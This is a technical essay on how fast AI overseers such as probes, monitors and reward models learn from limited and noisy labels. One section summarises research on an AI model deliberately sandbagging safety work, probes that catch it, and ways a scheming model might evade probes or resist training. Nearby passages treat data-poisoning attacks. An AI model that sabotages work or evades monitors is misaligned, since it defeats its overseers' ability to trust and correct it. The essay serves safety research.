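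In the table, e^(−o(n)) means nearly exponential. A learner can achieve e^(−n/ln n), for example, but not e^(−cn) with a constant c on every distribution. The entry for linear probes, o(n^(−1/2)), means that excess error multiplied by √n tends to zero, so the curve eventually drops below any fixed multiple of 1/√n. However, Hanneke and Moran prove that no specific faster rate, not even n^(−0.51), holds for every distribution. In the setting overseers are in, the universal guarantee for a linear probe can be only marginally better than the classical one.

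### When the faster rate begins

A universal rate has constants that depend on a distribution the developer doesn't know, so it can be useless in practice. Computers store weights with finite precision. If each of the probe's 3,584 weights takes 16 bits, the class has at most 2^57,344 rules. Because the class is finite, its learning curve is technically exponential in both settings. But ln|H| is then about 39,700, and if the best of the faulty rules has an error rate ε of one text in a million, the union bound |H|(1 − ε)^n doesn't fall below 1 until n reaches about 40 billion. The bound is crude, so error may fall much earlier, but the developer can't tell when just from knowing that the rate is exponential.

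Measuring only the early part of a curve can also mislead. On the fixed task with 999 rare kinds, a developer who went from 1,000 to 10,000 labels would see error fall from 0.49% to 0.45% and might reasonably conclude that it had reached a floor. A developer who started at 100,000 labels on the same task would conclude that error was still falling.

The objection to worst-case rates assumes a fixed distribution, which is doubtful for some overseers. When attackers adapt to each retrained filter, the task changes with the training set, much as it does in the construction behind the d/n bound. The objection is therefore most convincing for monitors of ordinary traffic, whose users are not trying to defeat them.

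### How the share of borderline cases sets the exponent

A developer who knows something about the labels can get a more definite rate. Write p(x) for the probability that an annotator calls response x unsafe, and call |p(x) − 1/2| the lean of x. A response that 95% of annotators would call unsafe has a lean of 0.45, and an evenly disputed one has a lean of 0. Tsybakov's noise condition limits how common the disputed ones are:

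P(lean ≤ t) ≤ C × t^(β/(1−β)) for every t > 0,

with β between 0 and 1. At β = 1/2 the right-hand side is proportional to t: if 2% of responses have a lean of 1 percentage point or less, about 0.2% have a lean of a tenth of a point or less. A higher β means fewer close cases. The condition also requires the best possible rule to be in the concept class, so it excludes misspecification.

The exponent follows from a rough argument. Suppose the learner gets responses with a lean below s wrong and the rest right. These make up a share m = s^(β/(1−β)) of all responses, ignoring constants, and supply about nm of the n labels. With d separate coins to judge, the learner has nm/d flips for each, enough to detect a lean of about √(d/(nm)). Setting this equal to s gives s^((2−β)/(1−β)) = d/n. Each wrong decision costs an excess error of 2s, so the total is of order sm = s^(1/(1−β)), which is

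(d/n)^(1/(2−β)).

At β = 0 this is the agnostic rate, and as β approaches 1 it becomes the realizable rate.

| β | Excess error falls as | Labels for a tenfold cut | Labels for 0.1% excess error, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−0.50) | 100 times | 1 billion |
| 0.5 | n^(−0.67) | 32 times | 32 million |
| 0.9 | n^(−0.91) | 13 times | 2 million |
| near 1 | n^(−1) | 10 times | 1 million |

Statisticians have known the exponent for about two decades, but the best upper bound for general classes exceeded the lower bound by a logarithmic factor. Hanneke and colleagues removed that factor in August 2026. Their algorithm repeatedly splits the inputs into regions with different levels of noise and picks a rule from the class that meets a separate error limit in each region. The standard method, which picks the rule with the fewest training mistakes overall, has a single error limit for all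 inputs. For d = 1,000, β = 0.5 and a million labels, the factor they removed is about 3.6, which matters more for theory than for an annotation budget. The guarantee holds only for sufficiently large n, so it too does not establish how large n must be before the rate applies.

Excess error can also make an overseer look better than it is. At β = 1/2, the share of responses on which the learner and the best rule disagree is of order (d/n)^(1/3). With d = 1,000 and a million labels, the excess error is about 1%, but the two disagree on about 10% of responses, ignoring constants. Most of these are near-ties, where annotators split almost evenly, so a wrong verdict adds little error when measured against the labels. The mistake matters more if annotators split only because a response's fault is hard to notice, as in Xing's example.

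### Choosing which cases to label

So far the labelled examples have been a random sample. In active learning, the learner sees many unlabelled examples and picks the ones that annotators should judge. For the monitor with evenly spread suspicion scores, the learner can find the cut-off by binary search. It asks for a label on the middle transcript, discards the half that the answer settles, and repeats with the rest. Ten labels narrow the cut-off to about a thousandth of the pool, which would take around 500 random labels. Twenty labels narrow it to about a millionth, which would take around 500,000. The number of labels grows as log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction in error takes three or four more labels, whereas random labelling needs about ten times as many. Voting reduces an algorithm's error in a similar way, with a roughly fixed number of extra votes for each tenfold reduction.

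Two things limit the saving. The first is that binary search needs an unsafe case to start from. Suppose the activations lie on a circle and the unsafe ones fill a single short arc containing a fraction ε of the examples. A linear rule with an adjustable cut-off can separate any such arc from the rest. Every label the learner requests comes back "safe" until it picks an example in the unsafe arc, and finding one takes about 1/ε labels however it chooses the examples. Rare failures of an AI system may be like this, with most of the labels used to find the first few.

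Label noise also limits how far active learning can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the best rule errs on 5% of the labels because annotators split almost evenly on 10% of the responses and agree on the rest, and the learner aims for an excess error of 0.1%. A wrong verdict on the disputed tenth adds 0.1 × 2s to the error, where s is the annotators' lean, the majority's share minus one half. The learner therefore has to detect a lean of half a percentage point, which takes about 40,000 labels in the disputed region for 98% confidence. Random labelling would put nine labels in ten elsewhere and need about 400,000 in total. Active learning needs a tenth as many, but with a noiseless threshold it would have needed only about ten labels. If the target were 5%, equal to the noise rate, the learner would have to detect a lean of 25 points, and 16 labels would be enough. Once the target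 falls well below the noise rate, active learning therefore loses its logarithmic saving and reduces the number of labels only by a constant factor, which depends on how small the disputed region is.

Hanneke proved in 2025, to leading order, how many labels agnostic active learning needs in the worst case. Hanneke and colleagues describe the strategy as similar to their own, since it also isolates the uncertain regions.

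Data pruning applies a related idea to examples that a developer already has. In 2022, Sorscher and colleagues argued that keeping only the most informative examples can make error fall faster than a power law in the number kept. Their evidence was a solvable model of a linear classifier and experiments on image classifiers. The gain depends on ranking the examples well. If the ranking needs the labels, pruning saves training compute but no annotation. Ranking by difficulty is a particular problem for overseers, because an easy case with a wrong label also looks difficult.

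### Removing deliberate sabotage

The arguments above treat an overseer as a learner that starts from nothing. *Theoretical predictions on the sample efficiency of training policies and activation monitors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers how this changes when the behaviour to be caught is intentional. In its example, an AI model deliberately does poor work on safety research, called sandbagging, and has to do so many times to cause serious harm. The developer can identify some of the bad actions, and can then either train the model itself (the policy) to stop or train a probe on the model's activations and reject whatever the probe flags.

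The author begins with the classical rates, which are d/N for the error with N clean labels and √(d/N) for the excess error with noisy ones. The author then tests the clean-label rate on a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary, which is the kind of rule a linear probe uses. The theory predicts that error falls as 1/N, but with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training neural networks in small steps, it fell more like 1/√N. The author takes 1/√N as the default prediction for how fast SGD learns.

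Here a real curve falls more slowly than the worst-case bound for a good learner, which is the opposite of what the universal theory suggests. The labels can't be the cause, because any linear rule that makes no training mistakes has an error of at most about (d/N) log(N/d). The algorithm could be the cause. Suppose the inputs have independent standard normal coordinates, and the learner averages all the examples after multiplying the unsafe ones by +1 and the safe ones by −1. Logistic regression started from zero weights takes its first full-batch gradient step in this direction. The average has a component of about 0.80 along the correct direction and random components totalling about √(d/N) in the others. Its angle from the correct direction is therefore about 1.25√(d/N), and the learned and correct rules disagree on a share of inputs equal to that angle divided by π, or 0.40√(d/N). With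 100 dimensions and 10,000 perfect labels, the error is 4%, although d/N is 1%. Further passes over the same examples might remove much of the difference.

With noisy labels, fast learning may also be possible in principle but computationally hard. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) shows that about d/ε labels contain enough information to learn a half-space to excess error ε when the noise is random and the inputs are Gaussian. It also gives evidence that efficient algorithms need more labels than that.

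A theorem on online learning also supports the 1/√N prediction, but only by analogy, because it assumes convex losses and the error rate of a half-space isn't a convex function of its weights. The theorem shows that over a series of N convex loss functions, SGD's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed parameters by at most about √N. This fits an error of 1/√n at step n, since 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is about 2√N. Unlike the classical bounds, the theorem holds even if the examples change over time, though when they change a lot, the best fixed rule may itself be poor.

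### Is it learning or elicitation?

According to the post, training against sabotage should do better than this default, mainly because the model already knows how not to sabotage, so training only has to elicit that behaviour, not teach it. The intent to sabotage may also appear clearly in the activations, which would make it easy for a probe to find.

If a single one of the 3,584 activations, with one sign or the other, reveals sabotage, the learner has only 7,168 rules to choose from. By the finite-class bound, it then needs about (ln 7,168 + ln 100)/0.01, or 1,350, labels for an error below 1% with 99% confidence. A general linear probe needs on the order of 3,584/0.01, or 358,000, in the worst case. A clear gap between good and bad cases, which the half-space experiment lacked, also helps. If activation vectors have length at most 1 and every example lies at least 0.1 from a boundary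 through the origin, the perceptron algorithm makes at most 100 mistakes, whatever the number of dimensions.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* supports part of this argument.

In that 2025 study of activation monitoring, asking a model directly whether a text showed the behaviour in question was a reasonable baseline that needed no labelled examples. Probes substantially outperformed it given enough training data. When compute allows, the researchers recommend combining the two methods by probing the activations of a model that has been told what to look for, because this makes better use of scarce labels. A model's existing knowledge can evidently replace some labels, though these results concern monitoring in general and not a model that hides its intentions.

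The post's other grounds for optimism depend less on learning rates. If a trained policy and a monitor made independent errors, their error rates would multiply, though the author calls independence a dubious assumption. Developers can make variations on the bad actions they have caught. Even if the labels miss one type of sabotage altogether, the best-fitting network may flag that type too, provided that sabotage is easy to represent and the exception is hard. An AI system may also have only a few opportunities when sabotage is worthwhile. If it has 50 such opportunities and 1% of its bad actions slip through, it would succeed 0.5 times on average.

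The author is more hopeful about monitors than about training the policy. A monitor has one narrow job and produces a single verdict, and a developer with many examples of good behaviour might train it to flag anything unusual. Also, as training improves the policy, the policy produces fewer bad examples to learn from. Suppose the rate of bad actions is 1/k after the developer has caught and trained on k of them. Over T actions, k grows only to about √(2T), so after 10,000 actions the developer has about 141 examples and the rate is 0.7%, compared with the 0.01% that 10,000 examples would give. If the rate instead falls as 1/√k, it is about 4% after 10,000 actions. A monitor that only rejects actions avoids this problem, because the policy isn't trained on the rejected actions and keeps producing bad examples.

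Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied spam and honesty detection with very few positive examples. Probes trained on those few and many negative examples did better, on average, than probes trained on equal numbers of each. This is useful to a developer who has caught only a few bad actions, because examples of good behaviour are easy to collect.

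The author gives several reasons why the elicitation argument might not apply at all. Probes break easily, and training may teach a model not to represent sabotage clearly. If a model schemes all the time, its activations may look much the same during bad actions as during others. On long tasks, sabotage may be harder to separate from useful work, and the model may reason its way to strategies for resisting training. Many actions labelled as sabotage will be honest mistakes, which puts the learner back in the noisy setting. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises similar doubts about eliciting a model's capabilities by training it on demonstrations. The method might need too many examples, and a model might do better with strategies unlike those that people demonstrate.

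## The view that random labelling errors slow learning but do not limit it

Suppose annotators know the right verdict on every response but randomly press the wrong button a quarter of the time. A monitor trained on their labels can still become nearly perfect, because the right verdict is the more common label for every kind of response. If the annotators instead get the same quarter of responses wrong every time, more labels only repeat the mistakes. How low the monitor's error can fall therefore depends on the pattern of the mistakes as well as their number.

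### Independent flips

Let a be a rule's true error, the share of responses on which it gives the wrong verdict, and let each label be wrong with probability η whatever the response. The rule disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong, so

error against the labels = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = η + (1 − 2η)a.

A perfect rule has an error of η against the labels. If η is below one half, every other rule has a higher error, and the rule with the lowest error against the labels also has the lowest true error. If the class contains a perfect rule, a learner with enough labels approaches it, although the learner's error against the labels never falls below η.

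Random labelling errors at rate η multiply the measured difference between two rules' error rates by 1 − 2η. At 25% noise, two rules whose true error rates differ by 2 percentage points differ by only 1 point when scored against the labels, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many labels. In general, noise multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 1.6 at 10% noise, 4 at 25%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. Angluin and Laird proved a guarantee with this factor for finite classes of rules in 1988.

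For a class with VC dimension d, Balcan and Haghtalab show that about d/((1 − 2η)ε) labels are enough for an excess error of ε against the labels. A true error of ε corresponds to an excess error of (1 − 2η)ε, so reaching that true error takes about d/((1 − 2η)²ε) labels. With d = 1,000 and a target of 0.1%, this comes to about 1 million labels without noise and 4 million at 25% noise, ignoring constants. The worst-case agnostic figure was 1 billion. Random flips require far fewer labels because annotators favour the right verdict by the same clear margin on every response, so there are no near-ties.

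For the averaging learner in the half-space example, random flips multiply the average's component along the correct direction by 1 − 2η and leave the random components as large as before. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 labels, 25% noise raises the error from 4% to about 8%, and getting back to 4% takes 40,000 labels.

### Errors that depend on the case

Real annotators make more mistakes on some responses than on others. If η(x) is the probability that the label on response x is wrong, each response that a rule gets wrong adds 1 − 2η(x) to its excess error, weighted by how common the response is. When η(x) never exceeds some ν below one half, a condition known as bounded or Massart noise, every mistake still raises a rule's excess error, so a perfect rule still has the lowest expected error on the noisy labels. The noise slows learning by a factor of at most about 1/(1 − 2ν)². Balcan and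 Haghtalab note that theorists often use this model for crowdsourced labels because they believe most labellers would get any given example right.

Uneven noise does more harm when none of the rules the learner can choose from is perfect. Suppose rule A is wrong on 10% of responses, all with clean labels, and rule B is wrong on a different 12%, where 40% of the labels flip. Compared with a perfect rule, A's error against the labels is 10 points higher and B's is only 2.4 points higher, so a learner picks B, the less accurate rule, however many labels it has. Uniform flips can't reverse the order of two rules like this.

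Bounded noise also creates a computational problem. With uniform flips, an efficient algorithm can learn a linear rule for any distribution of inputs. For bounded noise, Balcan and Haghtalab reported in 2020 that nobody knew an efficient algorithm that gets close to the best rule on every distribution. The best general guarantee was that the learned rule would disagree with at most about a fraction ν of the labels, where ν is the highest noise rate on any response. If annotators err 40% of the time on one response in a hundred and never on the rest, the best rule disagrees with 0.4% of the labels, but the guarantee allows disagreement with about 40%. For better-behaved inputs, such as Gaussian ones, an efficient algorithm can approach the best rule, though the number of labels it needs grows exponentially as ν approaches one half.

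Error has a true floor once η(x) is one half or more for some responses. When annotators only guess, their labels carry no information, and when most of them are wrong, a learner that follows the labels is wrong too. The fourth view covers this second case, which is systematic error.

Deliberate corruption can be worse still. Suppose an attacker replaces a random fraction η of the training examples with examples of its own choosing. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that no learner can then guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). An attacker who controls 5% of the data can force an error of 5.3%, and one who controls 10% can force 11%. The bound holds because the attacker can hide the right verdict on one kind of request. Suppose this kind makes up a share η/(1 − η) of genuine examples, and the class allows either verdict on it. Genuine examples are a fraction 1 − η of the data, so genuine requests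 of this kind make up a fraction η. The attacker adds the same number with the opposite label. The data now look identical whichever verdict is right, so the learner has to guess. An attacker who can choose which existing labels to flip does more damage by corrupting the same number of examples. Flipping half the labels on a kind of request that makes up 2η of the data leaves the learner guessing on all requests of that kind.

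### What agreement between annotators implies

Developers can't observe η directly, but they can measure how often two people agree. If two labellers each err independently at rate η on a choice between two responses, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

A = (1 − η)² + η² = 1 − 2η(1 − η).

Solving for the error rate gives η = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2. Even a perfect reward model would match only a fraction 1 − η of individual labels.

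Two of the agreement rates in the table come from *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), which reports them from earlier work. InstructGPT was a 2022 OpenAI model trained on human comparisons to follow instructions.

| Who judged the responses | Agreement | Implied error rate | Ceiling for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers for a summarisation dataset | 76% | 14% | 86% |
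| InstructGPT labellers | 73% | 16% | 84% |
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 25% | 75% |

The calculation assumes that every pair has a correct answer, that both labellers are equally reliable, that all pairs are equally hard and that errors are independent, and its result depends on each of these assumptions.

Labellers sometimes disagree because the two options in a pair are close in quality, not because a labeller made a mistake. When the true gap between the options is 1 under the Bradley-Terry model, two labellers agree only 61% of the time. A dataset made up entirely of such pairs would look about as noisy as Anthropic's.

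If the two labellers have different error rates a and b, the agreement rate A determines only the product (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b), which equals 2A − 1. The Anthropic researchers may well have been more careful than the crowdworkers. If the researchers had made no mistakes, the crowdworkers would have mislabelled 37% of pairs, and a perfect model would match 63% of their labels, not 75%.

Uneven difficulty lowers the ceiling as well. Suppose labellers made no errors on 46% of the InstructGPT pairs and chose at random on the other 54%. They would still agree 73% of the time, but a perfect model would match only 73% of their labels. The ceiling therefore lies between 73% and the table's 84%, provided that labellers are right at least half the time on every pair.

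Shared mistakes violate that last condition. Suppose all labellers make the same mistake on 10% of pairs and err independently 18% of the time on the rest. Any two of them again agree on about 73% of pairs. A perfect model would match 74% of their labels, while a model that had learned the shared mistake would match 84%. Agreement rates can't be used to distinguish this case from one with only independent errors, and even labellers who always agree could always be wrong.

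Another method looks for individual labels that seem wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, which finds probable labelling errors, on five public datasets. It flagged 48% of the labels in SHP, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 6% in UltraFeedback, 4% in NVIDIA's HelpSteer and 1% in PKU-SafeRLHF. The figure for HH-RLHF is well above the 25% implied by agreement, so at least one of the two estimates is far off. Low figures are also hard to interpret. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, which could repeat the same mistake and so produce labels that look consistent.

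### Several labels for each response

A developer can lower η by having several annotators label each response and taking the majority verdict. If their errors are independent, the majority of k annotators is wrong with probability at most e^(−k(1−2η)²/2), which falls exponentially with k. The table gives exact values for η = 25%, first with independent errors only and then with a further 5% of responses that every annotator gets wrong.

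| Annotators per response | Majority wrong, independent errors only | Majority wrong, with 5% shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 16% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 15% |
| 9 | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 21 | 0.6% | 5.6% |

With shared errors, the majority's error rate never falls below 5%, however many annotators vote.

Voting improves each label, but the same money could buy labels on new responses. Under the 1/(1 − 2η)² penalty, a learner that needs 1,000 clean labels needs about 4,000 single labels at 25% noise. Three votes per response reduce the noise to 16% and the penalty to about 2.1. The learner then needs only about 2,100 responses, but these require about 6,300 votes. With five votes per response, the total rises to about 8,000. If labels are the only expense, a developer does better to buy single labels on new responses.

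New responses often cost something too, because someone has to generate or find them. Let c be the cost of obtaining one response, measured in labels. At 25% noise, single labelling costs 4(c + 1) per clean label replaced and triple labelling costs about 2.1(c + 3), so triple labelling is cheaper once c exceeds about 1.2. At 10% noise the break-even point is about 4, because single labels are already fairly reliable. Asking for a third vote only when the first two disagree gives the same majority, and at 25% noise it reduces the average number of votes from 3 to 2.4, which lowers the break-even point to about 0.5.

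For an overseer, c differs greatly between the two classes. Ordinary safe transcripts cost almost nothing, but a developer who has caught 50 genuine acts of sabotage may have no way to get more. It therefore makes sense to have several people check each of the 50 and to label each safe transcript only once.

Choosing which labels to repeat can reduce the number needed even further. At 25% noise, the exponential bound requires about 110 votes per example for 99% confidence that the majority is right on all of 10,000 examples. Balcan and Haghtalab describe a 2017 result that avoids this much repetition. If the developer designs the data collection and the learning algorithm together, a class that can be learned efficiently from m clean labels needs only a constant multiple of m queries to a crowd. The result requires each new annotator to have an independent chance of being right, so it doesn't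 help with an error that the whole crowd shares.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Shen and colleagues tested robustness to label noise by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of comparisons. They trained reward models from four base models on each of four datasets. One of the datasets, LMSYS, collects users' votes on pairs of chatbot answers. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept the following shares of their peak accuracy on held-out comparisons.

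| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 89% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 79% | 93% | 95% | 85% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 93% | 94% | 92% | 91% |

Shen and colleagues call all four datasets extremely noise invariant, which is generous because guessing already gets half the comparisons right. A model with a peak accuracy of 70% would still score 66.5% if it kept 95% of that accuracy, but if it kept 79%, it would score about 55%, which is little better than chance.

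The accuracy losses are roughly as large as the theory predicts. Flipping 30% of labels should have the same effect as dividing the number of labels by 1/0.4², or 6.25, which means halving it about 2.6 times. The same factor applies whatever noise the dataset already contains. On PKU-SafeRLHF, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7%, depending on the model, so 2.6 halvings should lower accuracy by 6 to 12%. The measured losses were 6 to 15%. Reward models are robust to flipped labels partly because they gain so little from extra labels.

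Flipping did make the models less confident. As noise increased, their predicted probability that the better response would win moved towards 50%, as the Bradley-Terry model implies. With a true gap of 2, flipping 30% of the choices lowers the better response's share of them from 88% to 65%, and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.63. With 30% flipped, the fitted gap can't exceed 0.85, however large the true gap. The responses stay in the same order, so accuracy holds up, but a slightly better response and a vastly better one end up with similar scores. That could matter when a developer uses the size of the score, for example as a reward in training.

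A later analysis explains why noise harms some tasks more than others. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They assume that the model's internal representations of positive and negative examples form two clusters, with γ measuring how tight the clusters are. Their theorem covers a limited number of training steps. If the clusters are far enough apart, the error stays exponentially small in the number of dimensions as long as the flip rate is below

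1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N) ),

where N is the number of comparisons. As N grows, the tolerable flip rate approaches one half. For loose clusters, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2η)²), up to logarithmic factors, which contains the same penalty as before.

In simulations with 200, 600 and 2,000 examples, Im and Li found that accuracy stayed high up to higher flip rates when the training set was larger. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to recognise statements that express a given trait, with 0 to 50% of the labels flipped. Accuracy stayed high up to higher flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions". The average representations of the positive and negative statements were 18.3 apart for the first trait and 5.1 apart for the second. For both traits, an instruction-tuned version of the model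 separated the statements better and stayed accurate at higher flip rates. The more safety-relevant trait was more sensitive to label noise here, but two traits are too few to suggest a pattern.

With graded preferences, a labelling error can be milder than a complete reversal. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The researchers replaced a share of the training labels with random points on the scale and tested the resulting models on two public benchmarks. A random point favours the right response as often as the wrong one, so replacing 50% of labels removes as much information about which response is better as flipping 25%.

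| Labels replaced at random | Equivalent flip rate | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

An equivalent flip rate of 37.5% multiplies the number of labels needed by 16, so the roughly 8,700 training comparisons should have been worth about 540 clean ones. The model still scored 72% on RewardBench. Like the case for elicitation, this suggests that a pretrained model needs few labels to learn most of what it will learn from such data.

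Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their method withstands what they call systematic shift noise. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6% even when they shifted every label. However, each shift moved a label one level up or down at random, which can turn a mild preference into a tie but never reverses it. The result therefore gives no evidence about errors that annotators share.

Most of these experiments keep the number of labels fixed and vary the noise. They show that noise lowers accuracy for a given number of labels, which would happen whether it slows learning or limits it. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to hold the flip rate constant and keep adding labels. Im and Li's simulations do this over a tenfold range and support the view that noise only slows learning, but they use artificial data that fit the theory's assumptions.

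### How a model can memorise wrong labels

Random errors cancel only if the learner combines many labels to reach each verdict. An overseer could instead store every training example and give a new response the label of the most similar stored one. With enough data, the nearest stored response is almost identical to the new one, but its label is still wrong with probability η, so the overseer's true error tends to η instead of zero. If 25% of labels were wrong, a vote among the nine nearest examples would reduce the error to about 5%, and increasing the number of examples in the vote as the dataset grows would take it to zero.

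A large neural network trained with the logistic loss can behave like either version. Suppose 20% of comparisons have flipped labels and the model scores the better response g higher than the worse one in every pair. Each correct label pushes g up with strength 1 − σ(g), and each flipped label pushes it down with strength σ(g). At g = 0 the two pushes are equally strong, but correct labels outnumber flipped ones four to one, so g grows. At g = 1.39, σ(g) is 0.8 and the total pushes balance, since 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8. A model that can't tell mislabelled pairs from the others stops there, with every pair in the right order. A model with enough parameters can go further by learning details peculiar to each mislabelled pair and reversing its scores on those pairs alone. This lowers the training loss, but the reversals can carry over to new pairs with similar details. Stopping training early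 limits the damage, since the model usually learns the general pattern first.

The evidence on how much reward models memorise is indirect. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost more accuracy than the two smaller models on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, as we would expect if larger models memorise more. The chat version is the same size but lost much less. Afsharrad and colleagues found that one model trained without added noise predicted the exact preference level for 60% of training comparisons but only 30% of test comparisons, so it had fitted some details that didn't generalise. But when they added random noise, the fit to the training labels got worse, which suggests that the models weren't memorising most of the wrong labels.

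Pan and colleagues designed a training method that leaves out suspect labels. In each batch, it compares every label with the model's predictions for texts of similar meaning and drops the labels that fit worst. The share it drops matches the estimated noise rate. To test the method, they flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets, trained a small network on top of a frozen language model, and measured squared error against unflipped test labels.

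| Dataset | Ordinary training | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.057 |

Pan and colleagues attribute the weaker results of ordinary training to memorisation, but squared error also rises when noise lowers a model's confidence, which happens even in a good model. With 20% of labels flipped, a model that had learned the labels' true frequencies would give a clearly good response a probability of 0.8. That adds 0.04 to the squared error without putting any response on the wrong side of 50%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from restoring confidence rather than correcting verdicts.

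The filter also relies on wrong labels differing from the labels of similar texts. Random slips usually differ in this way. But when annotators consistently make the same mistake on a certain kind of text, the wrong labels match those of similar texts, so the filter keeps them and may discard the few correct ones.

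## The view that systematic errors in judgement set the lasting limit

Annotators who miss a fabricated citation in one response will probably miss one in the next, because checking takes effort and the text reads well whether or not the citation is real. Xing gives a mathematical model of how limited attention can produce shared mistakes like this, which collecting more labels only repeats.

### Attention and defaults

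Xing generalises the Bradley-Terry formula to

log odds of choosing the first response = b + βΔ.

The true gap Δ is the difference in reward that an annotator would settle on after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β ≥ 0 sets how strongly that gap affects the choice. (It is unrelated to the exponent in Tsybakov's condition.) The default b covers anything that pulls annotators towards one response regardless of its merit, such as a confident tone or its position on the screen.

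The formula draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information. β is lower when gathering information takes more effort. Xing treats the formula as a plausible assumption about annotators, not as a result that follows from the theory.

With no default, a gap of 4 at β = 0.1 gives the same log odds as a gap of 0.4 at β = 1, so a large but hidden flaw looks like a near-tie.

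A default can make the majority wrong. Suppose one response is plain but correct and the other is polished but subtly wrong. If the true gap is 2 in favour of the correct response and the polish creates a default of 1 towards the wrong one, the log odds of choosing the correct response are 2β − 1, so the majority chooses the wrong response when β is below 1/2.

| Attention β | Annotators who choose the correct response | Majority verdict as labels accumulate |
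|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | wrong |
| 0.25 | 38% | wrong |
| 0.5 | 50% | undecided |
| 1 | 73% | right |
| 2 | 95% | right |

At β = 0.25, extra labels make the majority verdict worse. The majority of 11 labels is right about 20% of the time, by luck, but the majority of 101 labels is right less than 1% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model can fit such data perfectly. If β is the same for every pair and each response has its own amount of polish, a reward score equal to β times the true reward plus the polish reproduces every choice probability. The reward model would then be well calibrated on held-out comparisons from the same annotators, even though it ranks some polished wrong answers above plain correct ones.

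### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Even without defaults, a Bradley-Terry fit can go wrong if attention varies between pairs. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. We might imagine that C contains an obvious mistake, B is the same answer with the mistake fixed, and A is a better answer whose advantage takes effort to see. The log odds favouring the better response are ε for A against B, ε for A against C, and 5ε for B against C.

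When ε is small, fitting the Bradley-Terry model to unlimited data amounts to least squares. With C's score set to zero and all three pairs equally common, the best scores satisfy

2r_A − r_B = 2ε and 2r_B − r_A = 4ε,

so r_A = 8ε/3 and r_B = 10ε/3. The fit ranks B above A, although most annotators prefer A. The order is the same at ε = 0.4, where solving the exact equations gives scores of 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B.

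| Pair | True gap | Attention β | Annotators who choose the better response | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

When all pairs are equally common, the fit ranks responses by their average share of wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A but 88% against C, for an average of 64%. B therefore ranks above A because it beats C on an obvious flaw, while annotators mostly miss A's larger advantage.

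The ranking also depends on how often the developer compared each pair. If the developer compared A with B 50% more often than each other pair, the fit would rank A first.

Adding up the log odds around a cycle of comparisons reveals this kind of trouble. If choices follow from scores, the sum around any cycle must be zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. To be consistent with the other two pairs, 92% of annotators would have to prefer A to C, instead of 60%. Xing proves that when comparisons connect all the responses, scores that reproduce the log odds exist if and only if every cycle sums to zero.

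In this example, a model that predicted each pair separately, instead of giving each response a single score, would get all three right. That change wouldn't fix the polish example, and the cycle check wouldn't detect the problem there, because a default attached to each response also cancels around a cycle.

### What choices alone cannot reveal

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, which corresponds to log odds of 0.4. Any of the following would produce that figure:

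| True gap in favour of A | Attention β | Default towards A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the last row, A is much worse than B. More comparisons would estimate the 60% more precisely but wouldn't favour one row over another, because the probability depends only on the sum b + βΔ. Xing shows more generally that, for any set of choice probabilities and any assignment of true rewards, some set of defaults makes the two consistent. Without defaults, the data are still consistent with any rewards that agree with the majority on each pair. A larger reward model can't resolve the ambiguity, and neither can a Bayesian prior unless it adds information about attention or defaults.

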